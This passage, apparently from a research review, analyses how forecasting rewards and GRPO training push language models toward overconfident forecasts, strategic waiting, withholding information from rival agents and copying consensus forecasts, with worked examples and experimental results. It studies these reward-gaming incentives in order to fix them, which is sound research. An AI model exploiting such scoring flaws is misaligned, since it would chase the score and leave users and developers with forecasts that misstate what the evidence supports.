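Real errors may also be lopsided. If a resolver misses 5% of the events that happened but never records one that didn't, the best report for an event with probability p is 0.95p. This turns 99% into about 94% and 10% into 9.5%, so the model becomes less confident about likely events and slightly more confident that unlikely ones won't happen.

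Testing cannot reveal the problem if the test set contains the same errors. If 96% of the recorded outcomes are Yes but the true figure is 99%, a model that assigns Yes a probability of 96% looks perfectly calibrated. Developers would have to check a sample of outcomes by hand to discover the discrepancy.

Some developers limit the log score's penalty on any single question, which can create a small incentive to move forecasts away from 50%. Ye and colleagues treat the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1%, even if the model said 0%. They point out that the score is then no longer proper. For an event with a true probability of 99.95%, a forecast of 100% scores slightly better than the honest one if the event happens and no worse if it doesn't. The gain is about 0.0005 and exists only for events that are almost certain. Ye and colleagues' main experiments use the Brier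 score, which needs no such limit.

### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average doesn't change the direction in which the score pushes the forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation can change it, because the standard deviation depends on how the forecast event turned out.

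Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model samples forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%. Under the Brier score, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it doesn't. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average, and then the average of this difference over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

| Forecast | Difference if Yes | Difference if No | Average, without division | Average, with division |
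|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

GRPO reinforces the honest forecast most if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but the 80% forecast most if it does. The large loss when the event fails to happen normally discourages exaggeration, and the division shrinks that loss more than the gain when the event happens. Turtel and colleagues gave the same reason for dropping the division.

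Ye and colleagues derive the probability towards which the standard version pushes the model. For each possible outcome k, it is

shifted target for k = [q(k) / (s(k) + e)] ÷ the sum of q(j) / (s(j) + e) over all outcomes j

Here q(k) is the probability the evidence supports for outcome k, s(k) is the spread of the rewards if k occurs, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula assumes a large group of answers based on the same evidence. If q is 70% for Yes and 30% for No, the spreads are 0.1 and 0.3, and e is close to zero, then dividing each probability by its spread gives 0.7/0.1 = 7 for Yes and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for No. The target for Yes is therefore 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%.

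If the spreads were reversed, the target would be about 44%. Ye and colleagues therefore stress that the division can also flatten forecasts, or shift probability between outcomes when there are more than two.

For yes-or-no questions, though, the spreads usually favour exaggerated forecasts. If the model's forecasts cluster around p, the spreads for Yes and No are roughly in the ratio 1 − p to p, under both the Brier and the log score. With a true probability of 70% and forecasts around 70%, the target is about 84%. When the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%, so the model ends up near certainty if nothing else intervenes.

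In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and gave each category its own true probability of Yes. In place of a language model, they trained a simple model that chose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category and was rewarded with the log score. With standard GRPO, it learned to give 99% whenever the true probability was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. In both cases, 75% of forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

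They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration gap was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%, respectively). PPO and RLOO, two other training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models. The predictions were about biological experiments rather than news events, but they isolate the effect well because the model could not search or choose when to answer.

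Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on news events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, and tested the models on 797 combinations of event and forecast date. The Brier score here covers several possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
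| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Most of the damage was to calibration, as the models became too confident in the outcomes they rated most likely. They still ranked the outcomes about as well, and the share of questions on which they gave the right outcome the highest probability did not change significantly. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training on the log score with the division appears to have been worse than no training.

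Invalid answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, where the model trained with the division gave 121 out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the model trained without it. Under the log reward, the numbers were 10 and 13, so invalid answers can't explain that gap. When Ye and colleagues compared the models only on forecasts that were valid for both, removing the division still improved both scores significantly.

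In Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket experiment, the model trained with standard GRPO made 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. The share was 7.9% for the model trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Some of the standard GRPO model's extreme forecasts were clearly unjustified. It gave a probability of exactly 0% to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, after reasoning that this was very unlikely. In another forecast, it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

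Removing the division caused some answers to mix Chinese with English or contain gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and trained on the larger set of questions. The gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

Levy's Wikipedia experiment is an exception, because it also divided rewards by their spread, but the models ended up always answering 50%. The mechanism described above doesn't predict this, since it should push a model that ignores the evidence towards whichever outcome is more common. Why the models stayed at 50% is easier to explain. Once every sampled answer is the same, the rewards are the same too, so GRPO has no difference to reinforce.

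### Rewards for being right and for being best

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that rewarding models only for correct answers gives them an incentive to guess when uncertain. For a yes-or-no forecast, such a reward might be 1 if the stated probability is on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. A model that believes an event is 60% likely then earns 0.6 on average whether it says 51% or 99%. The reward doesn't favour 99% over 51%, but it also doesn't correct a model that is already overconfident.

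Tan and colleagues place this reward at the overconfident end of a spectrum. Strictly proper rewards that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence of the same size are next to it, and rewards that do the opposite are at the other end. An ideal forecaster would report honestly under any of the strictly proper rewards, but a model that hasn't fully learned to do so may lean towards the mistake that is penalized less. In tests on mathematics and on questions about supplied texts, the trained models tended to differ from one another in the expected direction.

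Choosing the best of several forecasters gives them a stronger incentive to move their stated probabilities away from 50%, even if the score used to compare them is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the probability is 80%, and the other reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

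Luck should matter less over many questions, unless the outcomes depend on a common cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of coin flips in which every coin has either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads, depending on a hidden event with two equally likely outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden outcome should say 50% every time, for an average log score of −0.69. One who always says two thirds averages −0.64 if the guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong, or about −0.75 overall. That is a worse average, but in the half of cases where the guess is right, this forecaster will almost certainly beat the honest one over a long series. If a third forecaster always says one third, the honest forecaster will almost never come first.

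An election can play the same role for a set of questions about the following year's politics. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one that scores best on those questions may select a model that happened to bet on the winner. This can happen even if no model has an incentive to gamble. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that one election affects only one of the tests. They say it is unclear whether current models bet in this way.

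GRPO also compares answers with one another, but it gives every answer credit according to how far its score is from the average, rather than awarding a single prize. Subtracting an average preserves the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues use the same fact to design a fair competition, in which forecasters' relative scores determine their chances in a lottery for the prize. They warn against dividing each forecaster's score by the total instead, because the total depends on the outcome and dividing by it biases forecasts towards the less likely outcome. GRPO's divisor also depends on the outcome, which distorts forecasts too, but usually towards overconfidence.

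### Extreme forecasts after long training

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that models trained on outcomes may drift towards 0% and 100% after enough passes through the data. This is plausible because each question has only one recorded outcome. Once a model recognizes the tariff question and remembers that the answer was Yes, a proper score rewards it most for forecasting 100%, even if the evidence at the time supported 60%.

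The evidence for this warning is limited. Lee and colleagues cite the Polymarket experiment and report no measurements of their own. In that experiment, Turtel and colleagues linked the drift towards 0% and 100% to dividing by the standard deviation. They separately reported that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, but didn't say that this made the forecasts extreme. When Bereket and Leskovec trained their gene model for 16 passes without this division, it was still well calibrated on genes it had not seen in training. News events may be easier to memorize, however, so this result doesn't rule out the problem for forecasting models.

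Lee and colleagues also argue that extreme forecasts are a likely sign of poor searching and reasoning. That may well be true for training questions the model has seen before. But some events are almost certain, so developers need to check how often extreme forecasts come true before discouraging them.

Lee and colleagues discuss remedies such as stopping training early and keeping the target close to the market price. They describe a method from Halawi and colleagues that accepts forecasts up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market says 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. This limits overconfidence, but it would also teach a model with better evidence than the market to hedge.

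### Whether training makes forecasters too cautious

The clearest measured distortions are towards overconfidence, and their main cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all removed that step, so their results better show the effect of the score itself.

In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, and calibration improved under every rule. Training seems to have taught these models to give lower probabilities when the evidence supported No, rather than to hedge towards 50%.

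The scoring rule that improved calibration the least concentrates its penalties around 50%. It penalizes a small error near 90% about a thousandth as much as one near 50%, so it gives a model almost no reason to distinguish 90% from 99%. This may be why the model trained with it remained poorly calibrated, although the calibration figure alone doesn't show whether the model was too bold or too cautious.

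There are still reasons to expect some caution. Training rewards it when some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, and the log score rewards it when a model can't judge probabilities precisely. For an event with a true probability of 70%, saying 90% adds 0.15 to the expected log penalty, while saying 50% adds 0.08. Under the Brier score, either error adds 0.04 to the expected penalty.

Some developers also use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the original model hedges, the penalty tends to preserve the hedging. Turtel and colleagues used a small KL penalty in the Polymarket experiment but dropped it when they compared scoring rules, because training with it balances forecast quality against staying close to the original model.

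None of these experiments shows that training made a forecaster underconfident about distant events. Levy's models come closest, but they answered 50% to every question, not only those about distant events.

The lack of evidence doesn't rule out hedging on distant events, because the calibration figures combine forecasts regardless of how far ahead they were made. Suppose a model assigns 70% to distant events that happen 80% of the time and to near events that happen 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 70% of the events happen overall, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. To detect the hedging, researchers would have to measure calibration separately for each time to resolution and report whether the forecasts were too close to 50% or too far from it.

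## Scores that reward waiting

In every recipe described so far, the developers choose the forecast date. A forecaster that chooses its own date can improve its expected score by waiting for more evidence, without getting better at forecasting. Whether waiting improves the score depends on how the scoring rule counts the days before the forecaster answers.

### What a day's wait is worth

Suppose a calibrated forecaster reports probability p today and will report r tomorrow, after seeing more evidence. The average value of r it expects today must be p, because a forecaster that expected to report a higher probability tomorrow would already have reason to report a higher one today.

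An honest forecaster at p has an expected Brier penalty of p(1 − p). If it waits, its expected penalty is the average of r(1 − r), which works out as

E[r(1 − r)] = p − E[r²] = p(1 − p) − E[(r − p)²]

Both steps rely on r equaling p on average. Waiting therefore lowers the expected penalty by the expected squared change in the forecast.

For example, a forecaster might be at 50% on day one and know that the next day's evidence will move the forecast to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Either way the forecast changes by 0.3, and the expected penalty falls by the square of that change, 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The expected log score also improves, from −0.69 to −0.50.

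Because of the squaring, a 30-point change counts nine times as much as a 10-point change. The incentive to wait is strongest just before something informative, such as a vote or a court ruling, and almost disappears in a quiet week. Extra evidence never raises a calibrated forecaster's expected penalty, but it can mislead on a single question. In the example, the day-two forecast favors the wrong outcome one time in five, and the penalty is then 0.64 instead of 0.25.

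### How the score treats a missing forecast

Suppose the forecaster in this example can answer on both days or skip day one, and the question resolves after day two. The table shows the expected Brier penalty under four scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Answers on both days | Skips day one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last forecast counts | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.205 | 0.16 |
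| Average over both days, with a missed day counted as 50% | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Average over both days, with a penalty of 1 for a missed day | 0.205 | 0.58 |

If only the last forecast counts, the forecaster gains nothing by thinking about the question on day one. It can skip the day or enter 50% as a placeholder without changing its score. The placeholder would look like hedging to anyone reading the day-one forecasts.

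Averaging only over days with a forecast is worse, because it rewards the forecaster for skipping day one. The honest day-one forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25, which raises the average penalty from 0.16 to 0.205. A developer might create this incentive unintentionally by leaving blank days out of the calculation.

Scoring a missed day as a forecast of 50% removes the gain from skipping. The forecaster in the example does equally well either way, since it would have said 50% anyway. With any other belief it would do better to answer, but at 60%, answering lowers the day's expected penalty by only 0.01, which may not be worth an hour of research. A penalty of 1 for silence gives a much stronger incentive to answer, but not to do the research, because the forecaster can also avoid that penalty by entering 50%.

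Whether the average runs over days or over submissions also matters. If every submission counts equally, a forecaster can dilute a poor early forecast by repeating a later one. For example, one forecast with an expected penalty of 0.25 and nine with 0.16 give an average of 0.169. Weighting each forecast by how long it stands prevents this.

A developer who wants a model to update its forecasts might instead reward improvement over the model's own first forecast. In the example, an honest first forecast earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 on average. A forecaster that says 100% on day one, when its evidence supports 50%, has an expected penalty of 0.5 that day and earns 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 on average. An honest first forecast earns the least because it has the lowest expected penalty, which leaves the least room for improvement. Measuring improvement against a forecast that the model can't influence avoids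 this problem.

Training could teach a model to wait before committing to a forecast. Suppose GRPO compares four attempts at the same question and scores only the last forecast in each. Two attempts answer 50% on day one and stop, while the other two wait and answer 80% on day two. If the outcome is Yes, the early answers earn −0.25 and the late ones −0.04, so GRPO reinforces waiting. If the outcome is No, the late answers earn −0.64 and GRPO discourages waiting, but an 80% forecast implies that this happens only one time in five. This effect is inferred from the scoring rule, not from observed behaviour.

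### How Metaculus rewards early forecasts

Human forecasters have long been able to choose when to answer, and Metaculus has tried several ways to stop them from waiting until the last minute. It introduced time-averaged scores partly for this purpose. Metaculus' *New scoring system* says that the change rewards people for being right for as long as possible, instead of "just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". It also acknowledges that a last-minute forecast now has very little effect on the score. The site was considering basing part of the score on the final forecast and the rest on the average. This mixture would still reward honesty if the site fixed the proportions in advance.

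Metaculus illustrates the averaging with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster skips day one, says 40% on day two and 70% on day three, does nothing on day four, and says 80% on day five. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The 70% forecast counts twice because it was still in effect on day four. Without the blank first day, the average would be about +34.

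On the Baseline score, a missed day and a forecast of 50% both score 0, so Metaculus in effect counts a missed day as a 50% forecast. It advises people to forecast as early as possible if they think they can do better than 0. An honest, calibrated forecaster never expects to do worse than that.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. A missing forecast again counts as 0, but 0 now means doing as well as the others on average. Someone who expects to do worse than the others at first and catch up later gets a better score by waiting.

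Waiting also lets a forecaster copy others. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts and is usually better than most of them, so copying it earns a decent score with no work. Many tournament questions therefore begin with a Hidden Period, when nobody can see it. A forecaster can still wait until the period ends, so Metaculus sometimes penalizes waiting through coverage, the share of a question's lifetime for which the forecaster had an active prediction. If the Hidden Period counts for half of the coverage, someone who skips it can reach at most 50%, however short the period was.

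Until March 2024, Metaculus calculated tournament prizes by multiplying the exponential of a forecaster's total score by their coverage, so halving the coverage halved the result. It now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Squaring can also reward gambling, since an even chance of a total of 0 or 20 gives an average square of 200, while a certain total of 10 gives 100. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

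A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one specified time, usually when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Forecasters gain nothing by answering earlier or by waiting past that time. Most of the training recipes work like a spot score because they use one fixed date per question.

### Holding back information in a market

In a prediction market, a trader may wait in order to use what other people know. Many markets use a market scoring rule, under which anyone can change a single public forecast and gains or loses money according to how much the change improved or worsened it. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the payment under the logarithmic version. A trader who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ receives b log(p′/p), where b sets the size of the stakes. Moving the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.47b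 if the event happens and loses 0.92b if it doesn't. The paper also explains that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the market operator has to pay only the last trader's score.

This reward for improvement doesn't encourage a bad start, because a trader who first moves the forecast in the wrong direction expects to lose as much on that move as they gain by correcting it.

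A trader with only one chance to trade has no reason to be dishonest. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a market of this kind in which AI agents take turns trading, each starting with £1,000. A trader maximizing expected profit in the current round alone should trade until the price equals their own belief. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) add in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that honest trading is optimal only if traders ignore how their reports affect their later profits.

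To see why the condition matters, suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads. Anna has seen one coin and Ben the other. The market starts at 25%, and they trade in the order Anna, Ben, Anna. For each trade, the trader earns the amount by which it reduces the Brier penalty.

If Anna is honest, she moves the market to 50% when her coin shows heads and to 0% when it shows tails. Either way the change is 25 points, so she earns an average of 0.25², or about 0.06. Ben can now work out what Anna's coin showed and move the market to the correct answer, after which Anna has nothing left to gain.

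If Anna does nothing at first, Ben sees a market at 25% and knows only his own coin. He moves the forecast to 50% if the coin shows heads and to 0% if it shows tails. When the market is at 50%, Anna can infer that Ben's coin shows heads, so she moves the forecast to 100% or 0% and earns 0.25. This happens half the time, so she earns 0.125 on average, twice what she earns by being honest.

The calculation assumes that Ben takes Anna's silence to mean she has nothing to report, and that the two have different information. If they had both seen the same coin, Ben would have taken the whole profit while Anna waited. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) models such markets as games in which each trader's strategy can depend on their own information and all earlier trades. In its model, a truthful report is one that moves the market to the trader's current belief.

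The incentive to hide information arises when several models see one another's forecasts and developers reward them for beating the others, as in one of the experiments in the next part. It doesn't arise for a model that forecasts alone, because that model has nobody to hide information from.

### Agents that choose when to forecast

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation in which language models choose when to forecast. It replays the news from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. Its 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles, resolve between January 1 and March 28, and are all open from the first day. An agent can search a news archive up to the simulated date, submit or revise a forecast on any open question, and move on to the next day whenever it likes. As questions resolve, it learns the answers and its scores.

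The questions are open-ended. For each one, the agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so a confident correct answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer earns −1, and giving no forecast earns 0. Goel and colleagues define a time-weighted score as

time-weighted score = 100 × Σ over questions q of [ (1/T) × Σ over days t of S(q, t) ]

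Here T is the number of days question q was open, and S(q, t) is the score of the agent's current forecast on day t, or 0 if the agent had not yet submitted one. A forecast is scored each day until the agent replaces it or the question resolves. The agents are instructed to maximize this score and told that earlier forecasts matter and that unanswered questions contribute nothing.

A calibrated agent has no reason to wait under this rule. Goel and colleagues' proof that the score is proper implies that an honest forecast scores, on average, the sum of its squared probabilities. An agent that gives three possible answers 30%, 20% and 10% therefore expects to score 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 a day, more than the 0 it would get for silence. An overconfident agent may still do better by staying silent.

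Goel and colleagues tested GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. All except GPT 5.5 began with a negative average score. Those four would have scored higher on the first day by leaving every question blank, but they submitted forecasts.

The clearest failure was in updating forecasts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the clock. Goel and colleagues had to add instructions encouraging them to revise their forecasts. With them, DeepSeek V4 Pro updated its forecasts on almost every question and improved substantially. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates and performed poorly.

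Qwen3.6 Plus forecast on only 36.7% of the questions, while every other model forecast on all of them. It also took the fewest actions of any model and had the worst results, so it may have just done less work rather than responded sensibly to a score that gives 0 for no forecast and less than 0 for a bad one. An agent that leaves a question blank until it resolves also never uses the later evidence, so it isn't deferring.

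Without training on this score, the models mostly committed early. The instructions favoured early forecasts, so these results can't show whether the same models would wait if waiting improved their scores. Running FutureSim with a score that counts only the last forecast, or only the days with a forecast, would test that directly.

### What agents gained from later evidence

The value of waiting depends on whether an agent uses the evidence that arrives. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues stopped adding news after the first day. GPT 5.5's most likely answer at the end was right on 17.9% of questions, compared with 24.8% when the news kept coming. Without fresh news, it kept revising its forecasts but mostly became more confident in them, and its average score ended up negative.

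Another experiment came closer to measuring the benefit of deferral. Goel and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 each question separately, one day before it resolved. Its accuracy rose to 31.2%, but its Brier-based score was not significantly better than when it had updated its forecasts throughout the simulation. They attribute this to how it divided probability among the possible answers. The higher accuracy can't be due to later evidence alone, because the agent in the simulation could also update until the day before resolution. The separate prompts also let the model concentrate on one question at a time, with no earlier forecast to anchor it.

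Old forecasts can handicap a model. Goel and colleagues started all five models from Qwen3.6 Plus's first forecasts and measured how far each recovered. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved. None reached an average score of 0 by the end, even though they repeatedly received feedback from the simulation that their forecasts were scoring below 0.

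Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents became anchored to the bad forecasts. But the agents' instructions may have contributed, since they were not to redo a forecast from scratch and were to update only after finding specific new evidence. An agent that followed these rules would keep a bad forecast until some news contradicted it. If anchoring also happens without such instructions, an early forecast could harm later ones, and waiting would have an advantage unrelated to the scoring rule.

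Goel and colleagues also ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together, scored each against the others, and showed each one the previous day's average forecast. The copies' forecasts moved closer together, while those of copies running alone drifted apart. The relative score gave each copy an incentive to contribute something the others lacked, so the convergence looks more like copying than withholding information.

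Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, studied single updates. They paired Metaculus questions with related news items, making 1,613 pairs, and asked small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) for a forecast with and without the news. They compared each model's change with the change in the human community's forecast over the same period, because the eventual outcome doesn't show how much one article should have changed a forecast.

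Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often move in the right direction but not far enough, though their figures for direction are modest. When the models stated probabilities in words, the best one matched the human direction (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases. The best result rose to 49% when the models gave only the direction. The larger models did worse with all the news since the question opened than with only the latest item. In the main test, every model was further from the human forecast after the news than before it.

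Part of the problem may be that the models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of two or three percentage points. They are also much smaller than the models in FutureSim, and newer models may update better.

Updating too little on new evidence reduces the value of waiting, but less than one might expect. Suppose the evidence in the two-day example supports 80% or 20%, but the forecaster moves only halfway from 50%, to 65% or 35%. Its expected penalty on day two is 0.16 + 0.15² = 0.1825, so it still gets three quarters of the 0.09 reduction that a full update would have given.

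### Accuracy closer to the event

Live forecasts show the same effect of time. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected models' forecasts on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a prediction market, and grouped them by the time left until resolution. Brier scores for both the models and the market price generally improved as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market reacted faster to news near the end and overtook them.

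The models couldn't choose when to forecast. Yang and colleagues placed each forecast halfway between the previous one and the close, until the gap reached a minimum. If the first forecast came 16 days before the close, the next would come 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it. A plain average over these five forecasts would give the last four days three fifths of the weight, although they make up a quarter of the time. Averages over different schedules are therefore hard to compare, even when nobody is gaming them.

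Yang and colleagues excluded all forecasts from the last three hours because these mostly reflect access to the latest information. They also recommend comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment, because that price shows how predictable the event was by then. Scoring forecasts this way in training would remove the automatic reward for waiting. If the market also moves from 50% to 80% or 20%, a forecaster that matches it scores 0 on either day.

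A forecaster that can choose its date would still have an incentive to forecast when its advantage over the market is greatest. Judging by Yang and colleagues' results, that would often be early for the leading models, since they did best against the market far in advance. The comparison needs care because the models saw the market price in their prompts and could have used it, and because about three quarters of the events were in sports, where a market may stay open during the match and the price can change with every goal.

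### When to stop researching

An agent faces a similar choice within a single session: it can answer now or search for more evidence first. The mathematics is identical, although this isn't deferral. A score that counts only the final forecast rewards every search that is likely to change the forecast for good reason, however long the research takes.

Putting a price on research gives the agent a reason to stop. Chai and colleagues, whose model summarizes its findings after each stretch of research, analyse this case by writing the value of k stretches as

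J(k) = U(k) − ck

where U(k) is the expected quality of the forecast after k stretches and c is the cost of each one. If each stretch adds no more than the one before, the agent should stop when the next would add less than c. Research that would move a forecast from 50% to 80% or 20%, for instance, is worth doing only if it costs less than 0.09. Chai and colleagues prove that an idealized form of training finds the best stopping point, but they note that the proof doesn't cover the approximations used in practice.

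In their actual reward, one of the grader's fifteen criteria is whether the model stops or changes direction once the evidence becomes repetitive, but there is no explicit penalty per stretch. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote an average of 3.7 summaries per question and used its search tools 3.2 times per stretch. Afterwards, the two trained versions averaged 4.0 and 4.2 summaries per question and used the tools 3.0 and 3.1 times per stretch. Each question has one more stretch than summaries because the last stretch ends in a forecast. The model therefore used the tools roughly 15 or 16 times per question both before and after training, so training seems to have changed how often it summarized more than how much it searched.

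The research usually improved the forecasts. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a live benchmark, the version trained with PPO improved its Brier score from 0.200 at its first summary to 0.160 at its last. On questions from Polymarket, it improved from 0.177 to 0.147. Little of the gain came in the last quarter of the research. In one case, the model gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a report of a higher price. It lowered its forecast to 45% after taking into account that only prices after the market's creation counted. The event didn't happen, so the correction reduced the penalty from 0.96 to 0.20.

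The version trained with GRPO shows that more research can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. On ForecastBench, its average confidence in the outcome it favoured rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between the first and last summaries, while its Brier score, where lower is better, went from 0.176 to 0.183. The formula for the value of waiting equates the gain with the squared change in the forecast only when the forecaster is calibrated. A model that becomes more certain without good evidence changes its forecast without any gain.

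## Questions that can resolve early

Waiting improves a forecast because evidence accumulates, but the timing of a question's resolution can also reward a forecaster that has no evidence. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline, so one that resolves early always resolves Yes. This can distort training if the score gives early Yes outcomes extra weight, or if the dataset includes them but leaves out similar questions that are still open.

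### Averaging only until resolution

Suppose a question is open for two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening on day one and, if it doesn't, a 25% chance of happening on day two. The honest opening forecast is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If the event doesn't happen on day one, the honest forecast falls to 25%.

Now suppose the forecaster's score is the average of its daily Brier penalties up to resolution. If the event happens on day one, the opening forecast has all the weight in that average. Otherwise it has half the weight.

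| Outcome | Probability | Weight of the opening forecast, averaging until resolution | Weight with both days fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on day one | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes on day two | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the average stops at resolution, an opening forecast of p adds an expected penalty of

(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5)(1 − p)² + 0.6 × 0.5 × p² = 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

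This is lowest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.150. An honest forecast of 40% gives 0.156, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating, even though the Brier score is strictly proper on any single day. On day two, Yes and No are weighted equally, so 25% is still the best forecast.

The same thing happens with any strictly proper score whose weight depends on the outcome. If q is the honest probability of Yes, w is the average weight when the outcome is Yes, and v is the average weight when it is No, the best forecast is

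wq ÷ [wq + v(1 − q)]

In the example, half of the Yes outcomes have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0.5, so w is 0.75, while v is 0.5. The formula gives 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3), or 50%. An honest forecast is optimal only when w and v are equal.

To make them equal, the developer can fix the weight of each day in advance and give every day after resolution a score of zero. Each day in the example then counts for half, whatever happens. The opening forecast adds 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 40%.

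Metaculus does this and calls it score truncation. It compares the method to asking a separate question each day, with weights that nobody can change afterwards. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could say almost 100% at first, when the question can resolve only if the answer is Yes, and lower the forecast later.

The zero doesn't affect the incentive, because the forecaster can't change it, but it makes early successes look unimpressive. Someone who says 80% throughout a year-long question gets a Metaculus Baseline score of 68 for each day if the answer is Yes. If the event happens a fifth of the way through the year, their final score is only about 14, because the remaining days count as zero.

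### The flaw on Good Judgment Open

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proved that Good Judgment Open, a popular forecasting site, had this flaw. When a question resolved early, the site averaged the Brier score over the shortened period and gave the result full weight. Sempere and Lawsen call this truncating the participation rate, whereas Metaculus uses "truncation" to mean the solution to the problem.

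In the paper's main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves No. The opening forecast has a weight of 1 if the answer is Yes but only 2/52 if it is No, because the forecaster can switch to 0% after two weeks. The best opening forecast is therefore 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%.

They also consider an event that has a 1% chance of happening and can only happen on the first day of a two-year question. They give 99.86% as the forecast with the best expected score, but they calculated this by entering 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%, which is still far above the honest forecast of 1%.

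Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about Thai politics as evidence that the flaw affected real forecasts. The question was whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being Thailand's prime minister before April 23, 2021, and they thought the site's initial consensus forecast was much too high. This is only one question, and the forecasters may simply have misjudged the politics.

Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters were deliberately gaming the score, and the argument doesn't require it. People who happen to forecast too high early on would rise in the rankings, and others would adjust in response to their own scores. Reinforcement learning works similarly, making high-scoring answers more likely without requiring any understanding of why they scored well.

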